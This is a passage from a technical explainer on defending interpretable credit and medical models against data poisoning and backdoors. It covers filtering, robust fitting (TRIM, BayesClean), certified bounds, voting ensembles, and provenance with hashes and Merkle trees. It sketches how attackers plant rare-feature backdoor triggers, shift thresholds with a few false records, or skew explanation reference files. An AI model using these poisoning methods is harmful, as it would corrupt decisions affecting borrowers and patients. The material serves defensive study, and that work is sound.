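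*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a defender who tries to recognise a trigger when it arrives as an input. The attacker's strategy must work for a randomly chosen trigger, because otherwise defence would be impossible. Under this condition, an efficient defence exists for every class of models that is efficiently learnable, and for some that are not. Decision trees of moderate (polynomial) size are the paper's natural example of a class that is easier to defend than to learn. The paper also shows that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for programs of moderate size in general.

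A simplified calculation, which is not the original proof, suggests why backdoors are easier to detect in decision trees. Suppose all features are yes-or-no, independent and evenly split, so that a leaf three questions down covers an eighth of all possible applicants. If an honest tree and a backdoored tree, each at most three questions deep, treat one applicant differently, they also disagree about everyone who reaches the same leaf as that applicant in both trees. That group is at least 1/64 of all applicants, so a backdoor in such a short tree can't be rare. To affect no more than one applicant in 1,000 against the same honest tree, the backdoor would have to sit at least seven questions down, so a defender could flag any case that the tree decides only after unusually many questions.

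Real features are not evenly split, and manipulators choose their triggers. If only one applicant in 10,000 wants a loan for boat repair, a single question about the loan's purpose is enough to isolate a backdoor triggered by that answer. Someone reading the model could see the question, but would have to know that it doesn't belong there to recognize the manipulation.

### Poisoned explanations

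An applicant who is refused a loan rarely reads the whole model, but she may get a counterfactual explanation, which states the smallest change that would have got her the loan. *The Effect of Data Poisoning on Counterfactual Explanations* (Artelt, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) studies false training records that make this change larger for one person, for a group, or for everyone who was refused. The false records alter the model itself, and the explanation correctly describes the altered model.

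One of their theorems concerns linear support vector machines that perfectly separate the accepted and refused applicants in the training data. Suppose the lender looks only at savings, and the highest savings among refused applicants are 4,000 and the lowest among accepted applicants are 6,000. The model puts its threshold halfway between them, at 5,000. Adding one false record of a refusal at 4,800 moves the threshold to 5,400. The model still classifies every genuine record correctly, so a test on those records shows no loss of accuracy, but an applicant with 3,000 must now save another 2,400 instead of 2,000. She and the lender can both read the new threshold, but neither has any independent reason to think it should be 5,000.

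Other manipulations change the explanation without changing the model, because some explanation methods use their own data. Artelt and colleagues describe a simple method that finds the most similar past case with the desired outcome and presents it as the example to follow. If somebody removes accepted applicants with modest savings from the file it searches, the advice becomes more demanding.

A partial dependence plot has the same weakness. It shows how a model's average prediction changes with one feature:

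$$\text{PD}(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(v, z_i)$$

Here $v$ is the value of the plotted feature, and $z_i$ contains the other features of the $i$-th person in a reference file. Suppose a tree approves loans for everyone without a missed payment, and for others only if their savings exceed 5,000. If 40% of the people in the reference file have missed a payment, the plotted share of approvals rises from 60% to 100% as savings pass 5,000. If only 5% have missed one, the plotted share for the same tree rises from 95% to 100%, and savings hardly seem to matter.

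Artelt and colleagues object that earlier attacks on partial dependence plots and on SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the features, unrealistically assume an attacker who can change potentially every record. This criticism is fair if the attacker is an outside data supplier, but less so if the attacker is an owner who prepares the reference file for a regulator.

Interpretable models have an advantage here. Someone who can read the tree doesn't need the plot. In a linear score or an additive model, changing the reference file only moves the whole curve up or down, so the plot of the score can't misrepresent a feature's effect.

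## Filtering, robust fitting and proven bounds

Reading a model rarely shows which training records are false, so an owner who distrusts the data has to work on the records or the fitting. Filtering removes or corrects suspicious records before training. Robust fitting limits how much a record can change the model during training. A proven bound is a calculated limit on the harm that bad records could do if left in place. An owner can use these methods without knowing who supplied a record, but nearly all of them require an estimate of how many bad records to expect.

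### Filtering suspicious records

Nearest-neighbour relabelling assumes that similar people usually have similar outcomes. For each record, the owner finds, say, the ten records with the most similar features. If most of them have the other label, the owner changes the record's label to match.

In the earlier file of 100 loan applicants, 30 of the 31 people with high incomes in postcode A repaid. Suppose somebody changes three of those 30 labels to default. If the file contains no other features, these 31 people are all neighbours, and most are still labelled as repaid. Relabelling each person to match most of their neighbours corrects the three false labels, but it also overwrites the one genuine default.

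Relabelling is less reliable when neighbouring borrowers have mixed outcomes. In the leaf of 40 borrowers, three false labels changed the majority from default to repaid, leaving 19 defaults and 21 repaid loans. If each borrower's neighbours are the other 39, relabelling then marks all 40 loans as repaid. This is consistent with the tests against Timber, where relabelling worked much better on the easily separated tumour data than on the molecules.

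Under reject on negative impact, or RONI, the owner trains the model with and without a record, compares the errors on a validation set (records held back from training), and drops the record if it makes the error noticeably worse. RONI comes from spam filtering, where one message can change thousands of word weights. Jagielski and colleagues point out that it does not suit data in which each record has little effect. In the earlier regression with 5,000 genuine records, a single false record at (4, −6) would hardly change the error that RONI measures, although several hundred of them reversed the slope. On house prices, ridge regression had an 18% higher error with RONI than with no defence. The validation set may also contain false records.

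Both filters learn what a normal record looks like from data that may already be contaminated. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang state the general limit in the title of their 2022 paper, *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*.

### Limiting the pull of a record

Huber loss caps the pull that a record with a large residual has on the fitted line. It squares small residuals as usual but grows linearly beyond a chosen threshold, so a larger residual adds no further pull.

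Adding a false record at (0, −10) to the five records on a line of slope 1 lowers the whole least-squares line by 1.67. With Huber loss and a threshold of 1, the line drops by 0.2, and would drop by the same amount if the false outcome were −1,000. The false record at (4, −6), which reduced the least-squares slope to −0.43, reduces the slope under Huber loss to 0.6.

The cap applies to the residual, but a record's pull on the slope is the capped residual multiplied by $x$. The combined pull of the five genuine records is at most 2 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 2 = 6. A false record beyond $x = 6$ can outweigh them all, and the line must then pass within 1 of its outcome, however absurd that outcome is. This fits the earlier evidence that Huber regression withstands extreme outcomes but not records in the corners of the feature range. In one test by Jagielski and colleagues on house prices, the error of Huber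 regression was more than three times that of an undefended ridge regression.

### TRIM

Jagielski and colleagues proposed TRIM in 2018 as a defence for linear models. Suppose the file contains $n$ genuine records and $p$ false ones, and the owner knows $p$. TRIM looks for the $n$ records that a linear model can fit best:

1. Pick $n$ records at random and fit the model to them.
2. Calculate the residuals of all $n + p$ records under that model.
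3. Keep the $n$ records with the smallest residuals and refit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops changing.

The table shows TRIM running on the five records plus a false one at (2, −2), starting from a random subset that leaves out (0, 0).

| Record | Residual, first fit | Residual, second fit |
|---|---|---|
| (−2, −2) | −0.36 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | 0.12 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 0.61 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1.09 | 0 |
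| (2, 2) | 1.58 | 0 |
| (2, −2), false | −2.42 | −4 |
| **Slope** | **0.52** | **1** |

After the first fit, the false record has the largest residual. TRIM drops it, restores (0, 0), and recovers the line fitted to the honest records. Five of the six possible starts end this way. The sixth, which leaves out (2, 2), gets stuck because the false record tilts the line so far that (2, 2) has the largest residual and is left out again. With the false record at (4, −6), four of the six starts get stuck. The owner can try many starts and keep the fit with the lowest loss, but no efficient method is guaranteed to find the best set of records.

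If TRIM does find the best choice, its error has a limit. The $n$ genuine records are themselves one possible choice, so the winning set cannot have a larger total squared error than an honest model has on the genuine data. The winning set also contains at least $n - p$ genuine records. Writing $\alpha$ for $p/n$, the mean squared error on those records is at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\alpha} \times \text{the error of the honest model}$$

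For 20 false records per 100 genuine ones, the factor is 1.25. (This is the calculation for least squares. With LASSO or ridge regression, the penalty also enters the right-hand side.)

The limit does not cover the genuine records that TRIM discards, and there can be up to $p$ of them. Suppose a few patients have a rare gene variant and need a very different dose of warfarin. Their records lie far from the line that fits everybody else, so TRIM may discard them along with the poisoned ones, and the limit then does not guarantee anything about the doses those patients will get.

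In the 2018 tests, with up to 20% poison, TRIM's error was at most 1% higher than the clean model's for ridge regression and LASSO on all three data sets. On house prices with LASSO, it was 6% lower. TRIM was also the fastest defence compared, taking 0.02 seconds on the house data against about 16 for RONI. But TRIM had the correct value of $p$ in these tests, and the attacks were designed only to do as much damage as possible, not to keep the false records inconspicuous.

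### Rejecting records by predictive variance

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, found that existing defences for regression, including TRIM, weaken when poisoned records resemble clean ones, and can then do worse than no defence. They also object that most defences assume the owner knows what share of the records is poisoned, which is hard to estimate in practice.

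Their own defence, BayesClean, does without that number. It starts with a Bayesian linear regression, which gives each coefficient a range of plausible values instead of a single one. For a record with features $x$, the model then predicts an average outcome $\mu$ with a variance of

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{\beta} + x'\Sigma x$$

where $1/\beta$ is the noise in the outcomes, which the method estimates from the file, and $\Sigma$ describes the remaining uncertainty about the coefficients. If the model starts from weak assumptions, the second term is almost exactly $h/\beta$, with $h$ the leverage of the record. In a large file $h$ is tiny for most records, so $\sigma$ is mainly the estimated noise.

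BayesClean accepts a record whose outcome lies within $0.5\sigma$ of $\mu$, flags it for inspection between $0.5\sigma$ and $1.5\sigma$, and rejects it beyond that. These two thresholds stay the same for every data set and every amount of poison. The band itself adapts, because false records that follow a different pattern from the genuine ones leave larger residuals, which raise the estimated noise and widen the band. (The formulas printed in the paper compare $|y|$ with $|\mu + c\sigma|$, which selects a somewhat different set of records from the band that its text describes.)

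In an artificial example with one feature, TRIM began to miss false records once they made up about 24% of the training data, even though Carnerero-Cano and colleagues had given it the number of false records. By then the false records had probably moved the fitted line so far that genuine records had equally large residuals. BayesClean still filtered out the false records at 30%. On four real data sets, with 253 to 9,868 training records, BayesClean performed about as well as the other methods when the share of false records was low, and better than most of them when it exceeded 20% to 30%.

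Poisoning levels that high may be realistic for a network of identical sensors, where one security flaw can expose many devices. They would be very unusual for a lender or a hospital, and BayesClean has no clear advantage at the lower levels that lenders and hospitals should worry about. The comparison also had two weaknesses. The attackers did not know about BayesClean, so they could not adapt to it. TRIM and the other rivals that must be told how many records to reject were set to reject 40% at every level of poisoning, which is far too many when 5% are false and too few when 45% are.

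BayesClean can also waste clean data. In the experiments, it discarded the flagged records as well as the rejected ones. If the noise follows a normal distribution, only 38% of the records in a clean file lie within half a standard deviation of their predictions, so discarding both groups could remove most of the file. Inspecting the flagged records by hand would avoid this loss but would take staff time.

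Huber loss, TRIM and BayesClean each return a single regression with as many coefficients as before, so the model remains as easy to interpret. However, a good result against known attacks does not rule out an attack that would do more damage.

### Votes among separate trees

When models trained on separate data vote on a decision, counting their votes can prove that a certain number of false labels cannot change it. Suppose the lender divides its 10,000 loans into 41 parts, trains a tree on each part, and lets the 41 trees vote on every application. Each loan belongs to only one part, so a false label can affect at most one tree. If the trees vote 30 to 11 to refuse an applicant, nine false labels can change at most nine votes, leaving 21 to 20 for refusal, but ten could reverse the decision. ConceptGuard's certificate counts votes in the same way, but for trigger concepts instead of false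 labels.

The guarantee holds for any attack, including attacks nobody has invented yet, and whatever the training algorithm does with a false label.

The lender has to assign each loan to a part using only that loan's own features. If it assigned loans in rotation, one added record would shift every later one into a different part and could affect all 41 trees. Even under a features-only rule, changing a loan's features may move it to another part and so affect two trees. The vote of 30 to 11 therefore withstands nine false labels but only four records with altered features.

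Bagging gives each tree a random sample of the file instead of a separate part, so one false record can reach several trees, and the guarantee comes from probability. If each tree learns from 100 loans drawn at random with replacement from 10,000, and nine labels are false, a tree avoids all nine with a probability of $0.9991^{100}$, or 91.4%. Over all possible samples, the false labels can change at most 8.6% of the votes, so a lead of more than 17.2 percentage points is safe. An owner has to estimate the lead from a limited number of trees, so such a certificate usually holds only with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%.

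Both methods need a lot of data. With 41 parts, each tree learns from about 244 loans. Each tree would see only about one of the 40 borrowers with a missed payment and little in savings, too few to learn a rule for them. The vote would protect the lender from three false labels in that leaf, but only because the trees would no longer have a leaf for those borrowers.

The greater drawback is that the model is harder to read. If each tree contains three questions, the lender now has up to 123 questions and a tally. Anyone can still read a single tree, but the decision depends on the vote of all of them. A refused applicant could learn that 30 trees voted against her, for 30 reasons that may conflict. The lender could train one short tree to imitate the vote and show her that, but the certificate would not automatically apply to it. False labels that change the vote on other applicants could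 also change the short tree.

### Bounding one model's training run

The alternative is to keep the single model and calculate how false records could have changed it. Antidote does this for ordinary decision trees, and RobustRange does it for linear classifiers whose training labels may have been flipped. A third line of work covers any model trained by gradient descent, which starts with initial weights and improves them in many small steps.

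Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, replace each weight with an interval that starts as a single number. At each step, their method, Abstract Gradient Training, calculates the smallest and largest change the step could make if up to $n$ of the records in use were false, assuming the worst case at all earlier steps, and widens the interval to match. If every set of weights inside the final intervals gives an applicant the same decision, no attack within this limit could have changed it. The calculation typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training.

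The intervals are valid but often far too wide. Suppose a weight lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the next step subtracts a tenth of it. The true result lies between 0.36 and 0.54, a narrower range. Interval arithmetic ignores the fact that the amount subtracted depends on the weight, so it subtracts up to 0.06 from 0.4 and as little as 0.04 from 0.6. The resulting range, 0.34 to 0.56, is wider than the original. Such errors accumulate over hundreds of steps. The method also assumes the worst case for each weight separately, although no set of false records could be the worst for all weights at once. It allows $n$ false records in every batch (the group of records used in one step) instead of $n$ in the whole file.

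*MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) removes the error within each step. It writes the whole step as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers, and solves it twice for every weight, once for the smallest possible value and once for the largest. In the example above, this gives the correct range, from 0.36 to 0.54. Between steps, it still keeps only the intervals.

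On an artificial data set with 100 training points, this greater precision made no difference when the false feature values were very close to the true ones. When they could differ by up to 0.01, MIBP-Cert proved 81% of the test predictions both correct and safe, compared with 69% for Abstract Gradient Training. The models were small neural networks, but the method also works on tables of answers with a few options each. Lorenz and colleagues applied it to 714 responses to a health survey of people over 50. If every missing answer could have been any valid one, 95.8% of the predictions were still certain to stay the same. If people might have described their mental health as one grade better than it was, the figure was 91.5%. (The model was right about only 56% of people even when Lorenz and colleagues took all the answers at face value, so these are mostly guarantees of stability.)

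In February 2026, the remaining approximation disappeared. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, put the entire training run into one program with three groups of constraints:

- A switch for each training record, 0 if it is genuine and 1 if it is false, with at most $n$ switches on. A record with its switch on may take another label or other features, within stated limits.
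- Every step of the training, including each prediction, its loss and the resulting change in the weights.
- The finished model's prediction for each test case, with another switch for whether it is wrong.

A commercial solver then searches for the false records that cause the most errors. It tracks the damage from the worst attack found so far and a proven upper bound on the damage any attack can do. If the two become equal, the owner knows the exact worst case and has an example of it. If time runs out first, the upper bound still holds.

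| Method | Exact part | Model in the tests below | Training records | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract Gradient Training | None | Small neural network | 100 | 0.04 seconds per pass |
| MIBP-Cert | Each step | Small neural network | 100 | 19 seconds per pass or more |
| Single program | Whole run | Linear | 80, 100 and 320 | Up to an hour |

A pass is one run through the training data. The first two times come from the comparison by Lorenz and colleagues, in which training usually took five to ten passes. The hour is the time limit Sosnin and colleagues set for each problem.

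Within that hour, on the data set with 100 training records, the solver could prove the exact worst case only for up to five flipped labels. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100 and 1.2 billion ways to choose six. A lender's data set of 10,000 loans is far too large for the solver to prove the exact worst case. Still, the older interval methods could not guarantee anything in these tests, so even an unfinished run of the solver gave a better certificate.

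The certified model is an ordinary linear score, which in principle benefits people who read linear models. But each certificate assumes a fixed starting point and record order, so a lender that shuffles its records before retraining needs a new certificate. The method also does not apply to trees or to points cards with whole-number points, because gradient descent does not produce them.

None of these single-model certificates is as strong as those from a vote among many models. On images of handwritten digits with flipped labels, Abstract Gradient Training never did better than Deep Partition Aggregation, a voting method that used 3,000 models. As of October 2026, no method seems to give an owner both a single readable model and strong guarantees on data sets of realistic size.

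### Limits for any learner

Part of this shortfall is unavoidable. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) examines how well any training method can do against a manipulator who sees the training data and the target case, knows the target's true outcome, and can change a share $\eta$ of the records.

The answer depends on the VC dimension $d$ of the family of models, which is the size of the largest set of cases that the family's models can label in every possible way. A linear score with five features and a constant has a VC dimension of 6. The 6,080 short trees counted earlier have a VC dimension of at most 12, because 13 cases have 8,192 possible labellings, more than there are trees.

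If some model in the family is always right, the best achievable error is proportional to $d\eta$, as Hanneke and colleagues proved in 2022. Credit and medical data are messier, and even the best model makes mistakes. For such data, Chornomaz and colleagues proved that the best achievable error exceeds that of the best model by about

$$\sqrt{d\eta}$$

up to logarithmic factors. For a sense of scale, with $d = 6$ and 0.1% of the records false, $d\eta$ is 0.006 and its square root is 0.077. To halve the second figure, one has to cut the false records to a quarter. Collecting more data does not help if the share of false records stays the same.

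The square root comes from cases where the outcome is nearly a coin toss. Imagine 10,000 borrowers with identical features and an even chance of default. The number of defaults will usually be within 100 of 5,000, so a manipulator who can flip 100 labels, or 1%, can nearly always give either outcome the majority. The manipulator knows whether the target will default and gives the opposite outcome the majority. A model that predicts the majority outcome is then wrong about the target almost every time, whereas guessing would be wrong half the time. Hanneke and colleagues showed that a manipulator can do this to every deterministic training method, one that always returns the same model for the same data.

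The remedy is to randomize the prediction. Suppose the lender predicts default with a probability that rises steadily from 0, when 40% of the labels are defaults, to 1, when 60% are. Flipping 1% of the labels now moves that probability by only 5 percentage points, so the prediction for the target is wrong 55% of the time instead of almost always. However, randomizing adds some mistakes even when no labels are false. If 55% of such borrowers really default, the lender predicts default only 75% of the time and is wrong 47.5% of the time, whereas always predicting default would be wrong 45% of the time. A steeper rise would reduce these added mistakes but let each false label change the prediction more. The best compromise is a rise about as wide as $\sqrt{\eta}$, which explains the square root in the result.

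The factor $d$ reflects the manipulator's freedom to concentrate false records in one group. If a file consists of $d$ equally large groups that the model can treat independently, false records that make up a share $\eta$ of the file can make up a share $d\eta$ of the target's group. The three false labels in the leaf of 40 borrowers were concentrated in the same way. Simple model families have a low $d$, so in this respect they are easier to protect than complicated ones.

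Chornomaz and colleagues reach the optimal rate with a method that draws one model from the family at random, with a probability proportional to

$$e^{-k \,\times\, \text{errors on the training data}}$$

where $k$ sets how strongly the draw favours accurate models. Suppose the lender chooses in this way between the income tree, with 20 errors, and the postcode tree, with 24, and sets $k$ to 0.1. The income tree has a 60% chance of selection. After the three label flips described earlier, the error counts are 23 and 21, and its chance falls to 45%. Without the lottery, the same three flips would have replaced the income tree for certain.

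The draw produces a single short tree that anybody can read, so this defence avoids the problem of the 41 voters. But if an applicant would have got the loan under the other tree, the lender can no longer tell her that she was refused because of the data alone, since luck played a part. The lender could at least make the draw public. Chornomaz and colleagues prove that a suitably built learner keeps its guarantee even when the manipulator sees the random draws before choosing which records to change.

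### Why every bound needs a budget

Nine false labels cannot overturn the vote of 30 to 11, but ten might. The other certificates also provide a guarantee that holds if the number of false records stays within a stated limit. The file cannot show whether that condition is met. Suppose half of a lender's records show that people with savings repay and the other half show that they default. Either half could be genuine, and a defence that uses only the file has no basis for choosing between them. TRIM therefore assumes that genuine records outnumber false ones.

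BayesClean doesn't require the number of false records as an input, but its thresholds work only if the genuine records still dominate the fit enough for the false ones to stand out from the prediction. It also gives no guarantee for any poisoning budget.

Setting a very large budget for safety quickly makes a certificate useless. The broker described at the beginning supplied 200 of the lender's 10,000 loans. A decision can withstand 200 false labels only if the winning side leads by more than 400 votes, which requires at least 401 trees. With 401 trees, each would learn from about 25 loans, and all of them would have to agree. The lender can justify a smaller budget only if it knows how many records each broker could have affected, and it has to learn that from a source other than the training data.

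## Records of where data came from

A lender's loan file does not show how many of its records a dishonest broker could have affected. To find out, the lender needs data provenance for each loan, which is a record of where each piece of data came from, who handled it and how it changed.

| Question | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Who supplied it? | Broker 17 supplied the income and savings, the lender's repayment ledger the outcome |
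| When? | Application on 3 March 2021, outcome on 1 June 2024 |
| With what instrument? | Application software, version 5.2 |
| What has changed since? | Employee 9 changed the income from 18,000 to 28,000 on 5 March 2021 |

The first entry lists two sources because a record's features and label can come from different places. This broker can exaggerate an applicant's income but can't relabel a default as a repaid loan.

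*PROV-DM*, a general vocabulary for provenance from the web standards organisation W3C, defines provenance as a record of the people, institutions, entities and activities behind a piece of data. It warns that provenance is hard to express precisely for things that keep changing, such as the data behind a daily weather report. A borrower's savings also change, so the lender needs to add each new figure as a separate entry instead of overwriting the old one.

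### Integrity, origin and truth

Cryptography can provide strong evidence of a record's integrity (nobody has altered it since a given moment) and origin (the stated supplier really sent it), but it cannot establish that the record describes the world correctly.

| Event | What is wrong | Do hashes and signatures reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder changes "defaulted" to "repaid" in the stored file | Integrity | Yes |
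| A stranger submits a loan in a broker's name | Origin | Yes |
| A thief signs a loan with the broker's stolen key | Origin | No |
| The broker signs an application with an invented income | Truth | No |

The hospital that reported a cost of 38 instead of 20 could have signed its report, and every check would have succeeded.

Even a true measurement can mislead. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, in *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments*, imagine a regulator that puts sensors around factories to learn how each chemical affects air quality. The sensors sign their readings in a way that no other device can copy. A factory can still influence the model through what it releases near the sensors and when. The provenance records would show no problem, because the readings would be unaltered, from the right sensor and correct about the air around it. But the readings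 would give a false picture of what the chemical does, which makes this a case of strategic data shaping by measurement.

### Hashes, signatures and Merkle trees

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string called a hash, which is 256 bits long for the widely used function SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. If the lender records the hash of its file today and calculates it again next month, a match means the file is the same. The lender has to store the hash separately from the file, because an intruder who can edit both could replace the hash with one that matches the altered file.

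Harmless changes to the data also change its hash. An income of "18,000" has a different hash from "18000", so reformatting it looks like tampering. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) calls this need for an exact match a key drawback of cryptographic methods. Tables of loans are easier to handle than free text because the lender can require a set format for each field.

A digital signature ties a hash to a supplier. The supplier's software produces the signature by combining the record's hash with a private key, which the supplier keeps secret. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature means that a holder of the private key signed exactly this record. Somebody still has to check by other means that the key belongs to broker 17 and that broker 17 is a real company.

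Instead of signing 10,000 loans separately, the lender can use a Merkle tree to commit to all of them with one short string, called the root, which changes if any loan changes. With eight loans, the lender hashes each loan, then hashes the results in pairs to get four strings, then two, and finally the root.

To prove that loan 3 belongs to the set, the lender supplies three strings: the hash of loan 4, the joint hash of loans 1 and 2, and the joint hash of loans 5 to 8. Anyone with loan 3 can hash it, combine the result with these strings one at a time, and compare the final hash with the published root. The proof needs one string for each time the set can be halved, or about $\log_2 n$ strings for $n$ records. A million records need 20, since $2^{20}$ is 1,048,576. With SHA-256, the proof takes up 640 bytes, compared with 32 megabytes for a list of a million hashes.

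Dahme (2026), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, proposes using a hash tree to commit to the contents of a training set. Each record's hash covers both its data and its label. Before loading anything, the training program recalculates the tree's root and stops if it has changed. Because such commitments may have to remain credible for a decade or more, Dahme also recommends signatures that a future quantum computer could not forge.

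Dahme overstates the case when he calls these measures the only reliable defences against the label flips in his experiments. His list of possible attackers includes a compromised labelling company, which could flip the labels before anyone builds the tree. The tree would then preserve the false labels. *Attestream* (2026), a system that records data deliveries on a blockchain, has a similar limit. It can verify that a customer registered a hash for a model trained on the data, but not that the hash belongs to a genuine model.

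A Merkle proof also does not show whether a curator left records out. If the curator deletes the record at (4, −6) and then builds the tree from the other five, the root is still valid. The lender can guard against this by publishing a root for the incoming file before the curator handles it. An auditor who later gets that file can confirm that it is the original and test the curator's choices on it. Verifying that the training run used the committed data is a separate problem, which systems such as *Training Witnesses* (2026) try to solve.

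### Filtering by source

Knowing the source of each record also helps with filtering. RONI, which tests records one at a time, misses false records that do little harm individually. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, proposed testing all the records from one source together:

1. Group the untrusted records by source, such as a device, an account or a software version.
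2. Train one model on all the untrusted records and another without one of the groups.
3. Compare the accuracy of the two models on a separate set of trusted records.
4. If the model without the group is better, drop the group. Then test the next one.

If the several hundred false records that reversed the slope in the earlier regression all came from one supplier, training without that supplier would restore the slope to 1. The method also takes less computation than RONI. For 10,000 loans from 50 brokers, the lender tests about 50 groups instead of 10,000 single loans. The final model is still a single tree or points card.

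Baracaldo and colleagues tested the method on support vector machines. In one experiment, twelve devices supplied 1,000 records, including 200 false ones from two of the devices. The false records lowered accuracy by about 20% on average. The method needed at least 120 trusted records to do better than no defence, and with 280 it did almost as well as perfect detection.

A second experiment varied the share of dishonest devices. These are the accuracies, in per cent, with 50 records from each device:

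| Dishonest devices | Perfect detection | No defence | Filtering by source | RONI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.1 | 85.8 | 83.4 | 89.0 |
| 20% | 93.0 | 62.1 | 72.8 | 65.9 |
| 30% | 92.6 | 50.2 | 73.0 | 50.6 |
| 40% | 92.7 | 50.0 | 73.8 | 50.0 |

When 10% of devices were dishonest, the most realistic case here for a lender, filtering by source was worse than doing nothing. Wrongly dropping an honest device removes all 50 of its records, and Baracaldo and colleagues warn that such mistakes can be very harmful.

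Their follow-up paper therefore added a calibration step. The owner first measures how much accuracy changes when groups of trusted records enter or leave the training data, then drops a supplier only if removing it improves accuracy by an unusually large amount. With 300 trusted records, this version still helped when seven out of ten devices were dishonest. But the threshold in the tests was one standard deviation above the average change. If the changes follow a normal distribution, about 16% of honest suppliers, or eight out of 50, would be dropped. The owner can raise the threshold, but will then miss more dishonest suppliers.

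Another version works without trusted records. It splits every group at random into a training part and an evaluation part. When it tests a supplier, it removes that supplier's records from both parts, so no supplier can influence its own evaluation. In a small simulation, removing the false records only from the training part appeared to lower accuracy from 82% to 78%, because the false records in the evaluation part now counted as errors. Removing them from both parts raised accuracy to 93%.

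In a test on handwritten digits, this version helped when less than 25% of the data was false, but not at 25%. Without trusted records, dishonest suppliers can also help one another get past the filter. An accomplice's records still look suspicious in their own test, so Baracaldo and colleagues recommend retesting all the remaining suppliers whenever the filter drops one. With 50 suppliers, this could take up to 2,500 tests instead of 50, although testing the most suspicious suppliers first reduces the work.

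Trusted records are a weak point when the method uses them. *SAGE* (2026) points out that many defences depend on a set of verified examples, and that assuming the set is clean is a bigger problem than its size. One detector compares images with 100 verified ones, and a single poisoned image among the 100 made it perform worse than a random baseline.

A small trusted set can also miss a targeted attack. The leaf of 40 borrowers with a missed payment and little savings is 0.4% of the lender's file, so 280 trusted loans would include about one such borrower. A supplier who reversed the decision for that leaf would hardly change the accuracy that the filter measures.

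Like TRIM, the filter can discard honest records of unusual people. If one clinic treats most of the patients with a rare gene variant, a warfarin model may do better on other patients without that clinic's records, in which case the filter would drop them. *Like Oil and Water* (2025) found that methods designed to help small groups can make the opposite mistake and keep poisoned records, because they have difficulty distinguishing them from legitimate ones.

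The method has since led to a patent, *Detecting and mitigating poison attacks using data provenance*. *UTrace* (2024) traces attacks after they have done damage, in settings where organisations train a model together without showing each other their data. Both papers by Baracaldo and colleagues tested the filter on support vector machines, apart from small simulations with logistic regression. They provide no evidence of how well it works for decision trees, where one supplier's records may have no effect until a few more are added.

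### Capping each supplier's share

Provenance also helps the lender justify a particular poisoning budget. If each of 50 verified, independent suppliers provides 2% of the data, one dishonest supplier can poison at most 2%. More generally, if no supplier provides more than a share $c$ and at most $m$ are dishonest, the budget is at most $mc$. The lender still has to assume a value for $m$, but it is easier to judge how many of 50 known companies might be dishonest than how many of 10,000 loans might be false.

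In the warfarin experiment mentioned earlier, a poisoning budget of 2% raised a typical model's error by about 30%. The same budget would also be enough to overturn a vote among models if the false records could be anywhere in the data. But a lender that knows who supplied each loan can train each of 50 trees on one supplier's loans. A dishonest supplier then changes at most one vote, so a result of 30 to 20 withstands four dishonest suppliers. As with any such vote, anyone who wants to understand the model has to read 50 trees instead of one.

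In a single tree, capping each supplier's share of the whole file does little to protect a small leaf. Two per cent of the lender's file is 200 loans, while the leaf holds only 40. However, a tree is simple enough that the lender can list the suppliers behind each leaf. Reversing this leaf's decision takes three relabelled loans, so if no supplier provided more than two of the 40, no supplier can reverse it alone by relabelling.

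Caps can waste a lot of data when suppliers differ in size. Suppose one large hospital provides 3,000 of 10,000 patient records and 35 small ones provide 200 each. With 36 suppliers, the lowest possible cap is 1/36, or 2.8%. To meet it, the owner would have to discard 2,800 of the large hospital's records, or give them very little weight, although nothing suggests they are false.

The 2% limit depends on all 50 suppliers being verified and independent. The table shows how the limit changes if some are unverified or not independent.

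| What is wrong | Share that one manipulator or group controls | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, but one supplier is dishonest | 2% | – |
| Five of the suppliers are really one company | 10% | Checks of owners, licences and bank accounts |
| Three real suppliers work together | 6% | Hard to detect from provenance alone |
| Thirty suppliers use the same compromised software | 60% | The software version in each record |

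*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* notes that if a system learns from its users, an attacker can add malicious data by opening an account. Capping the data accepted from each account doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can open more accounts. Requiring signatures doesn't help either, since anyone can generate a thousand keys. The cap works only if new identities are hard to get, for example because each one requires a broker's licence or an inspected clinic.

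Real companies can collude, but Baracaldo and colleagues assumed in their first paper that sources are independent. Suppliers may not need an agreement. For example, Medicare's private insurers all gain from recording more diagnoses, so a cap on each insurer would not limit their combined effect.

Suppose 30 of the 50 suppliers are clinics that send blood samples to laboratories that use the same software, and somebody tampers with an update. The clinics are real, independent and honest, and their signatures are valid, but 60% of the data may be false. A detailed provenance record is very useful here because the owner can group the records by software version and test each group with the filter of Baracaldo and colleagues. The owner can also calculate the largest share of the data that depends on any one laboratory, program or intermediary, and use that as the budget if it exceeds the largest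 supplier's share.

### Guidance and standards

Official advice already recommends much of this. In *AI Data Security* (2025), the NSA, CISA and the FBI, together with security agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advise organisations to:

- keep provenance in a signed database to which people can add entries but in which they cannot change old ones
- use hashes to detect changes during storage and transfer
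- have the person who revises data sign the revision
- check the database's certificate before each training run, and stop the run if the check fails
- consider requiring outside suppliers to certify that their data contain nothing known to be compromised

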